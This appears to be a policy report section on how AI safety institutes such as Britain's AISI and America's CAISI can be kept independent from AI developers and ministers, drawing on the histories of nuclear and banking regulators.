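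Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts from the recordings in September 2014. The New York Fed said that it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision, and that it had dismissed her for poor performance. Goldman said it did have a policy. A judge had already rejected Segarra's lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether her conclusion about Goldman was correct.

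The published extracts show supervisors worrying about their relationship with a bank they had the power to punish. Nobody in the extracts offers a bribe or a job, so a cooling-off period would probably have changed nothing. The extracts are a small part of the recordings, and they don't show that the Fed should have stopped the Santander deal.

Written dissent would help more with this problem. If a tester who disagreed with a report could attach a signed note to the file, managers could still overrule the tester but could not remove the disagreement from the record. An institute could also put someone who has never worked for a developer on each team, and move testers between developers every year or two, though they would need time to learn how each new company's systems work.

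### Japan's no-return rule

Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's main nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry of economy, trade and industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the ministry's offices throughout their careers, so an inspector who was strict with the industry might soon work in an office that promoted it. The 2012 law that created the Nuclear Regulation Authority barred its staff from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear energy, but allowed exceptions in unavoidable cases for the first five years.

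The rule had two large gaps. The authority applied it only to the offices that promote nuclear energy, so staff could return to other parts of their old ministry. It also didn't stop officials from joining the authority. Many of the authority's first staff came from the old safety agency, and by July 2022 former economy ministry officials held the three top posts in its secretariat.

In December 2022 the authority acknowledged that its staff had met the ministry's energy agency seven times that year about letting reactors run longer. The meetings began before the authority's commissioners took up the subject in public. The authority then began publishing records of its meetings with the offices covered by the no-return rule. The rule may have made staff less anxious to please a future boss, but it didn't end old working relationships. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the rest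 of Japan's reform.

A similar rule for AISI or CAISI would protect staff from political control more than from developers' influence. It could stop a tester from moving straight to an office that seeks investment from AI companies. A permanent ban would be too restrictive for a small institute, because the institute can't offer most people a whole career and other departments also need officials who understand AI.

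### Which rules are worth the cost in expertise?

When testers sell their shares in developers, the institute removes a direct conflict of interest and loses little expertise. If a tester owns £1 million of a developer's shares and a critical report lowers their price by 2 per cent, the tester loses £20,000. The institute should require testers to sell their shares in all developers before they test any of them, since bad news about one company can raise the share price of another.

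A recruit should also take no part in testing a former employer's models for a year or so, but could still explain to colleagues how they work. If a small institute has nobody else with the right skills, it could let the recruit run the tests, provided that someone without ties to the company writes the conclusions. Anyone discussing a job with a developer should stop testing its models at once, as American law already requires.

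Cooling-off periods are harder to judge. PBS quoted Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures American bank deposits, calling for a lifetime ban on officials working for institutions they had regulated. A similar ban on AI testers would rule out most of the best jobs in their field, and many would never join an institute. Retention was already a problem for bank regulators. Lucca and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. People with postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than their colleagues.

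A six-month wait would cost less, if it applied only to people who had recently tested the developer they wanted to join and the institute went on paying them. Suppose that 15 such testers left AISI each year, on an average salary of £105,000. Paying them for six months would cost

15 × £105,000 × 0.5 = £787,500,

or about 1.3 per cent of a £60 million budget. The British rules already allow departments to pay people who have to wait. Six months is also long enough for much of what a tester knows about a rival's unreleased models to go out of date. But a tester with a £400,000 offer would still lose about £147,500 by waiting, and some would refuse to join an institute on those terms. The developer might make up the difference with a signing bonus, which the institute should require the tester to declare.

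Higher public pay avoids that deterrent. Governments are unlikely to match developers' salaries, but they could narrow the gap enough to keep people who like the work, especially if they offered permanent posts to staff first hired for a fixed term. An institute could also publish yearly totals of how many testers came from each developer and how many left for each, without naming junior staff. If one company regularly hired the people who had just tested its models, outsiders would know to look more closely at those tests.

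## Where in government should an institute sit?

Staff rules restrain an institute's testers, but a minister or president can still replace its director, move it to another department or close it. How easily they can do so depends on where the institute sits in government and whether a law protects it.

| Placement | Example | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a ministry that promotes the industry | CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | The commerce secretary and the president | Its superiors also want the industry to grow |
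| Unit close to the head of government | AISI since July 2026 | The prime minister | Its influence depends heavily on one politician's interest |
| Statutory body without enforcement powers | Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) | Its own members, whom the chancellor can dismiss only if a committee of MPs agrees | Ministers can ignore its findings |
| Independent commission with enforcement powers | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as Congress designed it in 1974 | Commissioners, whom the president could dismiss only for serious failings | Its protection lasts only as long as courts and legislators uphold it |

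### AISI's move to the prime minister's office

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was also trying to attract AI companies to Britain. On 21 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT and moved AISI to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. He could do this without an act of Parliament because no act had created AISI. Four months later, AISI's web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described the institute as part of DSIT.

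The response to the letter shows what AISI gained from the move. Its two directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November about the growing risks from AI, and he asked them to publish the letter. According to 10 Downing Street, he also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Testers several layers down in a ministry would have struggled to get that response from a head of government.

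But Burnham had been responsible for AISI since July, when AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). His interest grew after the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. A later prime minister might care less. AISI would still have an AI minister to speak for it, but LBC reported that Burnham gave the current one, Kanishka Narayan, his seat at the Cabinet table, and a later prime minister could take it away.

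The move has not separated AISI from the promotion of AI either, since Burnham wants the new committee to "unlock the opportunities of AI" as well as manage its dangers. AISI's leaders are also becoming policy advisers. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Her two posts make ministers more likely to hear about test results, but they could also make it awkward for AISI to publish results that reflect badly on a policy she helped to shape.

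### CAISI inside the Commerce Department

CAISI's director reports to the head of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary, who reports to the president. The Commerce Department exists mainly to help the economy grow, and Transformer notes that this goal could conflict with CAISI's work on safety.

In April 2026 the White House bypassed this chain and removed Collin Burns four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Fall had little say in the largest decision of his tenure. Politico named seven officials in the administration's first discussions of Mythos, and none of them worked for CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday.

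The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had meanwhile invited two White House officials to manage CAISI jointly, according to CNA. One of them, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. A White House official later blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the plan to move three senior CAISI officials closer to the president's advisers. CAISI is therefore formally part of a department that promotes industry, but has informal managers in the White House. Congress will find it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision than if the president had moved CAISI openly, as Burnham moved AISI.

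The AI Security and Innovation Act, one of two bills that would change CAISI's position, would write the institute's current duties into law, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department. But writing its duties into law would not have protected Burns from dismissal. To protect a director, Congress would have to restrict the grounds for dismissal, and the Supreme Court has made such restrictions much harder to defend.

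The draft Great American AI Act, written by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further. It would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have CAISI license private organisations to audit developers' models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. When Transformer described the bill, it had not been introduced and had lost most of its Democratic support because of a clause overriding state AI laws.

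Some legislators have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead. Each has relevant expertise but also its own interest in AI. The campaign group ControlAI advises against the military and the intelligence agencies because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for testers to work with American companies. Moving CAISI out of Commerce would remove one conflict of interest, but Congress would need to check what the new department wanted from developers.

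### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private American companies build reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe.

Two years later a group of companies asked to build the Fermi reactor, an experimental design, near Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC allowed construction to begin anyway and at first withheld the advisers' report. In 1957 Congress responded by establishing the advisers' committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in law and requiring it to review reactor applications and make its reports public. The Fermi reactor had an accident in October 1966, when a loose metal plate blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody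 was harmed.

By 1972 doubts about emergency cooling systems had led to long public hearings, at which some of the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) own experts disagreed with its position. The oil crisis of 1973 gave Congress another reason to reorganise, because it wanted one agency to develop new sources of energy. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 moved the AEC's research and promotion work to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department, and its licensing and safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Five commissioners run the NRC for staggered five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. Under the act, the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

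The NRC took most of its first staff from the AEC. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It found that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. Kemeny's commission also thought that having five commissioners run the NRC left nobody clearly in charge, and it recommended a single head whom the president could dismiss. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chair more power.

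Five commissioners with fixed terms are harder for a president to control than one director, but Kemeny's recommendation suggests that they may also act more slowly and find it easier to blame one another. An institute that has two weeks to test a model before release could not wait for five people to agree on each test. If Congress wanted a commission for CAISI, the commissioners could set general policy and leave the tests and reports to a director.

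### Japan before and after Fukushima

When the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, Japan's main nuclear safety agency was still part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which in July 2012 called the accident "profoundly manmade" and concluded that the industry had captured its regulators.

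Kurokawa's commission found that the safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, and that the plant's owner, TEPCO, had done nothing to prepare. Yet the agency gave TEPCO no specific instructions to fix this. The commission also found that another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told power companies they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, and had then asked them to write the justification for that decision.

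Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission reported to the prime minister, not the economy ministry. It had only a small staff and relied on others for much of its information. Its failure suggests that reporting to the head of government does little to prevent capture if the regulated companies have most of the expertise.

The Diet replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The authority is administratively part of the environment ministry, but the law makes it independent. The prime minister appoints its five members with the Diet's consent and can dismiss them only on grounds listed in the law. In July 2013 the authority introduced stricter standards and applied them to existing plants as well as new ones.

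Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 14 of them had restarted by the end of 2024. The authority was less strict than that number suggests, because courts and local governments delayed several restarts and some companies closed old reactors to avoid the cost of upgrading them. Its individual decisions are better evidence. In 2019 the authority refused to extend a deadline for building defences against terrorism, and the Sendai 1 reactor had to shut down the following March. It barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant from 2021 to 2023 because of poor security. In November 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time under the new standards, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

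The Fukushima accident probably explains some of this, since any regulator would have been stricter afterward, with the public watching and the old rules discredited. But the authority made the Tsuruga decision 13 years later, when the government wanted more nuclear power, which suggests that the authority's legal independence also mattered.

The government got some of what it wanted another way in 2023, when the Diet moved the limit on how long reactors may operate out of the authority's law and into one that the economy ministry administers. The authority's members approved the related safety rules four to one. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, argued that no new scientific finding justified the change. An independent institute could lose part of its work in the same way, for example if ministers gave tests of AI agents to a body they controlled more closely.

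### Independent bank supervisors

The nuclear evidence comes from only two countries, but there is broader evidence from banking. *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020) measured how independent bank regulators and supervisors were in 43 countries between 1999 and 2019. Legal reforms that gave them more independence were followed by a drop in the share of bank loans that borrowers had stopped repaying, with no sign that banks became less efficient or profitable.

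This supports legal independence, but it can't show how much of the improvement independence caused. Countries often reform supervision after a crisis, when they also tighten other rules and bad loans would be falling anyway as the economy recovers. The study also deals mainly with independence from government. A supervisor with a secure legal position can still defer to banks, as the New York Fed's examiners did. And bank supervisors can order a bank to change its lending, while AISI and CAISI have no comparable power over developers.

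### How the NRC lost its independence

After about 50 years of legal protection, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost much of its independence in about one year. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the NRC cannot publish a draft rule until the White House agrees to it, and that the president settles any disagreement. Political control did not always suit the industry. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but the White House had still not cleared it in February 2026.

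A second order, in May 2025, applied only to the NRC. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) required the NRC to cut staff, decide on new reactors within 18 months and treat "facilitating nuclear power" as part of its mission. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026), the NRC's new mission statement still leaves promoting nuclear power to others.

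The order also required the NRC to shrink its safety advisory committee, which had objected to the Fermi reactor, to the legal minimum size. The NRC issued a rule to do this in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported that the committee would no longer automatically review applications to extend a reactor's licence, and would lose its power to recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days.

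In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quoted a White House spokeswoman saying that organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson said Trump had fired him without cause, but he did not go to court. Ho Nieh, a Republican, took over the rest of Hanson's term and became chair in January 2026. If Hanson had stayed, Democrats could have kept their majority until at least mid-2027, when the next Democratic term expires.

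Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies cite an earlier approval by the Energy or War Department as evidence that a reactor design is safe. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the NRC says it will still review each application independently. It may do so, but it has lost over a tenth of its staff, and one commissioner told Congress that the most experienced staff had left. An overworked reviewer will be tempted to accept another department's conclusion.

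None of this proves that any reactor has become less safe. The five commissioners, including those Trump chose, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the NRC's independence was critical to the future of American nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* (2026).

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed most of the remaining legal protection. The case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom Trump had dismissed without claiming any of the reasons the law required. The justices ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners, because the agency exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. They overruled a 1935 decision that had protected such agencies. In a separate case the same day, they upheld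 similar protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history.

Lawyers differ slightly on how far the ruling reaches. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), an essay by the law professor Jud Mathews, treats the NRC's independence as over. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court ruled only on the FTC but treats other agencies' protections as precarious.

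Congress can still require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders, or require a quorum before the agency can act. A quorum rule would suit an AI institute badly. When a licensing body lacks a quorum, companies may have to wait for their licences, but if vacancies stopped a testing institute from working, developers could release their models without any warning from it.

### Should the tester also enforce the rules?

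Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers to decide how much risk society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the limits, according to SCL's summary of its plan. The regulator could pause dangerous training, stop a model's release or suspend a service. The Tony Blair Institute had also opposed making AISI a regulator, and proposed a technical body at arm's length from ministers.

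ControlAI instead wants the institutes in both countries to become regulators. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the American institute into a commission outside the Commerce Department that both studies and licenses advanced models. Its British version would have made AISI the regulator but kept it under DSIT, a ministry that promoted AI.

Combining testing and regulation in one body has practical advantages. Few people can test a leading model, and two bodies would compete for them. A regulator without its own testers might also misunderstand AISI's results, or wait weeks for an answer while a model was on sale. The main drawback is that developers will be less candid with a body that can fine them. A combined body may also be tempted to adjust its findings to suit its decisions. If it has already allowed a release, a later test that reveals a serious danger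 is evidence of its own mistake. A separate tester has no release decisions to defend, and outsiders can see when the regulator ignores the tester's advice.

France recently gave up that kind of separation in nuclear safety. Its regulator, ASN (about 500 staff), made decisions, and a technical institute, IRSN (about 1,700 staff), studied the risks. IRSN published its opinions, so the public could compare them with ASN's decisions. In February 2023 the government proposed merging the two to speed up decisions while it planned at least six new reactors. IRSN's staff went on strike, and the National Assembly rejected the merger in March. The government then introduced a separate bill, which Parliament passed in 2024, and the combined authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025.

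Supporters argued that a single body would waste less effort and recruit more easily. Opponents feared that managers who wanted a quick decision would pressure the experts. The law tries to prevent this by requiring ASNR's internal rules to distinguish the staff who assess a risk from those who prepare the decision. It is too early to tell whether that works, because the distinction matters most when experts find a problem that would delay an important project. ASNR started with many more specialists than AISI has, so a merged British body would find it harder to staff two separate teams.

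In the United States, *Slaughter* adds a legal reason to keep the testing institute separate from the regulator. As the Regulatory Review explains, the Court left open the possibility that the head of an agency with no executive power could be protected from dismissal at will by the president. Regulating companies, judging cases against them and suing them all count as executive power. An institute that only tests models and reports what it finds might therefore still be able to have a protected director, though no court has decided this. If the institute could fine developers or force them to hand over models, its director would probably lose that protection.

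Congress could give a regulator the power to obtain models from developers, and the regulator would pass them to the institute for testing. The president could still order the regulator not to request a particular model, but could less easily punish the testers for their findings.

Britain does not face this choice, because its courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. The chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's leading members. Parliament could give AISI's director the same protection and let AISI keep a right to access models. A government with a large majority could repeal the law, but it would have to defend the repeal in Parliament, whereas Burnham moved AISI without a vote.

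## Who should oversee the institute?

A director whom ministers can't easily dismiss still has to answer to someone, or nobody may notice when the institute becomes lenient, careless or slow. Developers and ministers also have reasons to influence the overseer. How well it can resist them depends on who appoints it, which of the institute's records it can read and whether it can publish its findings.

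| | Governing board | Advisory committee | Inspector general | Legislature or national auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Set policy and overrule the director | Give advice that the institute may reject | Investigate officials and recommend changes | Question officials, examine spending and, for a legislature, change the law |
| Who appoints it | Usually ministers or a president | Often the body it advises | In large American departments, the president with the Senate's consent | Voters choose legislators, who have a say in choosing the auditor |
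| Access to documents | Whatever it asks the institute for | Whatever the law or the institute provides | Nearly everything the agency holds | A legal right for auditors, but committees often have to bargain |
| Power to publish | Controls the institute's reports | Depends on the law | Reports to the legislature and publishes most unclassified findings | Broad, except for secrets |
| Main risk of capture | Developers' employees could vote on tests | Members may want grants or jobs from developers | The president may dismiss a troublesome inspector | Members may want investment or donations from developers |

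### Developers' employees on a board

Developers have the most to gain from a seat on the institute's governing board, because board members can change its decisions before outsiders see them. Banks have long had such seats at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where they elect six of the nine directors.

Stephen Friedman chaired the New York Fed's board in September 2008, when Goldman Sachs came under the Fed's supervision. He was also a director and shareholder of Goldman, which the Fed's rules did not allow while he chaired the board. The New York Fed asked for a waiver, and Friedman bought more Goldman shares before the waiver was granted. He also led the search that resulted in William Dudley, a former Goldman economist, becoming the New York Fed's president. Friedman resigned in May 2009 after the press reported his purchases.

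The New York Fed said he had broken no rules, and its directors took no part in supervising individual banks. But they chose the president, who was in charge of the supervisors. In 2010 Congress stopped the three directors who represent banks from voting on the choice of president.

A developer's employee on an AI institute's board would create a similar conflict even if they never discussed that developer's model, because they would still help choose the director and decide which risks to test for. Developers can instead give the board their views in writing. Former employees are harder to exclude, since a board without any might not understand the tests. They could serve after selling their shares in the developer and waiting a year or two.

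### How Parliament oversees AISI

Ministers oversee AISI directly. It has a chair and a vice-chair but no statutory governing board. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, set up an expert advisory board in 2023. Two early members, Matt Clifford and Paul Christiano, took posts in September 2026 at Anthropic and on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Neither move suggests that their advice in 2023 was biased. But declarations of current interests don't cover future jobs, so advisers may need a cooling-off period as much as testers do.

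Parliament's committees can question AISI but have trouble doing so quickly. The Commons business committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026. The committee's chair complained in a letter to AISI's director that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then offered a date when members would be away for the party conferences.

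AISI finally appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from current staff of four developers, and last from AISI and senior officials. This order let members compare what the developers and AISI said about their work together. AISI had just changed departments, which may explain the delay, but a committee that needs three months to arrange a meeting can't follow tests that last a few weeks.

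The move to the prime minister's office has also made it less clear which committee is responsible. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's remit is to examine the department it is named after, and AISI is no longer part of that department. The AI minister works in both the department and the prime minister's office, so the committee can still examine AISI through the minister. Burnham answers for his own office to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees. 10 Downing Street reported that he discussed AI there on 30 November, but prime ministers usually attend only a few times a year.

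A parliamentary committee can also fail to get an answer from the government. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the Commons science committee asked the next government to name any developer that refused to give AISI early access to its models. In January 2026 a minister was still refusing to discuss which models AISI received.

The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter from the same committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, about Clifford's plan to hold his posts at Anthropic and ARIA at the same time. She asked the AI minister whether a conflict of interest could ever be too serious to manage through recusal.

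The National Audit Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents from government departments. Its head serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only by both Houses of Parliament. But the law stops it from questioning the merits of a policy, and its auditors would need outside experts to judge whether a test for biological weapons was hard enough.

Some of AISI's work is too secret for an ordinary committee. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies, can see classified material, but the prime minister has to clear its reports before they are published. The committee sent Boris Johnson a report on Russia in October 2019, and the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. A committee like this could read AISI's unpublished findings, but it would need a deadline for the prime minister's decision,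 especially now that AISI is part of his office.

### Who can investigate CAISI?

The Commerce Department's inspector general can read CAISI's records and question its staff, and the commerce secretary can't lawfully stop an investigation. An investigation would be a good way to find out what CAISI's managers did after White House officials told them in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments. But those officials work outside the department, and the inspector general can't make them testify.

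Inspectors general are also easy to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. An inspector who saw this might hesitate to investigate the White House's treatment of CAISI.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is better protected. Its head serves a 15-year term, which Congress can end early only by impeachment or a joint resolution. Congressional committees can also summon CAISI's leaders, but forcing them to attend usually requires the majority party's consent. If that party supports the president, a minority member may be able to do little more than write a letter.

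CAISI's parent body, NIST, has an advisory committee that reviews NIST's policies and budget. By law, most of the committee's members must come from American industry. That makes sense for an agency that helps manufacturers measure things accurately, but the committee would be a poor judge of whether CAISI was too lenient with American developers.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created a panel of experts to support the AI Office. The European Commission selects up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI companies, take instructions from no one and declare their interests publicly. Developers can have seats on a separate advisory forum, alongside researchers and civil society groups.

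The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer on its behalf.

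An alert makes it harder for the AI Office to claim later that it did not know about a danger. It also gives cautious officials grounds to open an evaluation, which a developer might otherwise treat as an accusation. However, the Act lets the Commission decide whether to act on an alert, sets no deadline for a reply and does not require anyone to publish it. The Commission could therefore quietly ignore an alert about a politically important company.

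The panel is designed mainly to watch AI models, and it watches the AI Office only indirectly. It also helps the office develop its tests, so members may be slow to criticise methods they worked on. The European Parliament and the European Court of Auditors can examine the office from outside, but neither specialises in testing AI.

### Few proposals for a board

Most proposals for AI safety institutes cover the institute's powers in much more detail than who should check how it uses them. A House of Lords committee addressed a related problem in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, it called for "enhanced governance measures" in the technology department and regulators to reduce the risk of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". That phrase, "enhanced governance measures", is broad enough to mean a board, a stricter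 conflict-of-interest policy or a training course.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) recommended that the British AI safety institute have the power to obtain models and block their release, and that it work closely with regulators in fields such as health. The paper did not suggest a board to oversee the safety institute.

The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to be at arm's length from ministers and suggested the National Data Guardian as a model. The Guardian is a single official who advises on the use of patients' data and is legally independent of the health department. The Tony Blair Institute also warned that an earlier British body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was meant to become independent but never did. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* recorded a government promise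 to put AISI on a statutory footing, which the government has not yet kept.

Other proposals concern oversight of the companies. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI in Britain. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee wants an independent statutory body to supervise AI firms and impose sanctions. Such a body would depend on good testing and might complain if AISI's was poor, but it would not oversee AISI.

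Piper Alderman reported that Australia's parliamentary inquiry recommended a standing committee on AI. Members who stayed on such a committee for several years could learn enough to notice when an institute's answers changed. The British business committee has promised some of this persistence in its long-term inquiry, including returning to questions that officials leave unanswered.

### Advice before a reactor opens

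The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which objected to the Fermi reactor, shows how advisers can provide oversight without the power to give orders. The American nuclear regulator's commissioners appoint up to 15 members for four-year terms, but the members choose their own chair. By law, the public can read the committee's reports unless they are classified.

In 1966 the committee worried that melting fuel in the new, larger reactors could break through the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public. It drafted a letter calling for better protection but agreed not to send it when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promised a special task force. The AEC did ask for stronger emergency cooling in some new plants, but it issued general criteria only in 1971, after the failed tests in Idaho. By not sending the letter, the committee gave up its best means of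 pressuring the AEC.

The committee had more success with a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale. Its cooling water contained boron, which slows the nuclear reaction. In 2020 committee members worried that, after certain accidents, water with too little boron could collect outside the core and then flow into it, which might restart the reaction. NuScale added holes to part of the reactor so that the water would mix better. The committee recommended the design that July, and the regulator's staff approved it the next month.

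The staff had also studied the boron problem, so the committee doesn't deserve all the credit. Nobody can show that the committee prevented an accident, since NuScale had not built the reactor. But the members raised their concern while the design was still fairly cheap to change, and they knew enough to question the company's engineers about their calculations.

An AI institute could use similar advice when it plans its tests. For example, a committee might point out that a cyberattack test gives the model too little time or money, and the testers could correct this before they started. The institute should have to answer the committee in writing. The reactor committee's advice will be easier to ignore now that the committee has lost its right to a prompt answer on proposed rules.

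### The delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse

When workers found the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid in March 2002, only a thin steel lining held back the cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could have found the damage earlier. In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in the tubes through its reactor lid, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year.

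Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it shut the plant for refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close it sooner but accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that December that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC had, in effect, demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close the plant, although its rules required only doubt that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and said his staff had made the decision on safety grounds.

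FirstEnergy later accepted that its employees had given the NRC false information about past inspections, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC staff had therefore based their decision partly on bad evidence. The deception does not fully answer the inspector general's criticism, because the staff had drafted a shutdown order without knowing about it.

The inspector general's report came about ten months after the hole was found, too late to prevent it. But it examined why managers had let the plant keep running, which the NRC's own task force had left out when it reviewed how inspectors missed the corrosion. In 2004 the GAO found that the NRC still lacked specific guidance on when to order a shutdown. The NRC disagreed that it needed such guidance, and neither the GAO nor the inspector general could force it to write any.

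The inspector general could reconstruct the decision because the staff had put the shutdown order in writing. If an AI institute's managers softened a finding in conversation and kept no draft, even an inspector with full access might find no evidence of it.

### How IndyMac's capital arrived early

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), whose income came from fees on the companies it supervised, helped the mortgage lender IndyMac by delaying a decision and by letting it backdate a payment. IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company in May 2008, and a senior OTS official let it record the money as if it had arrived by 31 March. This kept IndyMac above the minimum for a "well capitalised" bank in its first-quarter accounts. Below that minimum, it would have needed special permission to keep taking deposits through brokers, an important source of funding.

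IndyMac failed that July. The Treasury Department's inspector general found the backdating during a review that the law requires when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large amount, and he disclosed it in December. He then looked for other cases and reported in May 2009 that several more thrifts had backdated capital. An outsider who knew only about IndyMac could have mistaken the backdating for one official's lapse.

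Earlier disclosure would probably not have saved the bank, because $18 million was small compared with the roughly $10 billion its failure cost the insurance fund. But disclosure might have made regulators act a few weeks sooner, which could have reduced that cost. The law required the inspector general to review the bank without waiting for a minister to ask, but only after it had failed.

Reviews of an AI institute need an earlier trigger, because the equivalent of a bank failure might be a cyberattack on hospitals. A review could start automatically whenever a developer or minister gets a serious finding removed, or when the institute cuts a test short. Fear of a review might also stop some officials from giving way to pressure. This deterrence is hard to measure, since nobody records the favours that officials decide not to do.

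### The cost of being reviewed

Reviews take testers away from their work. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. If each review used ten days of staff time, all 16 would take

16 × 10 = 160 days,

or less than one full-time post at an institute with over 100 technical staff. The same reviews would cost CAISI more than three times as large a share of its staff. Several overseers asking for the same papers in different formats would raise the cost further, so the institute should keep a single file for each test, with its plan, drafts, comments from the developer and reasons for changes.

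Delay could do more harm than the lost staff time. If testers have a model for 15 working days before its release and a committee takes ten of those days to approve their plan, only five remain for testing. The committee could instead approve standard plans twice a year and spend a day or two on any unusual test. It should not have to approve the final report, because a few absent members could then delay an urgent warning.

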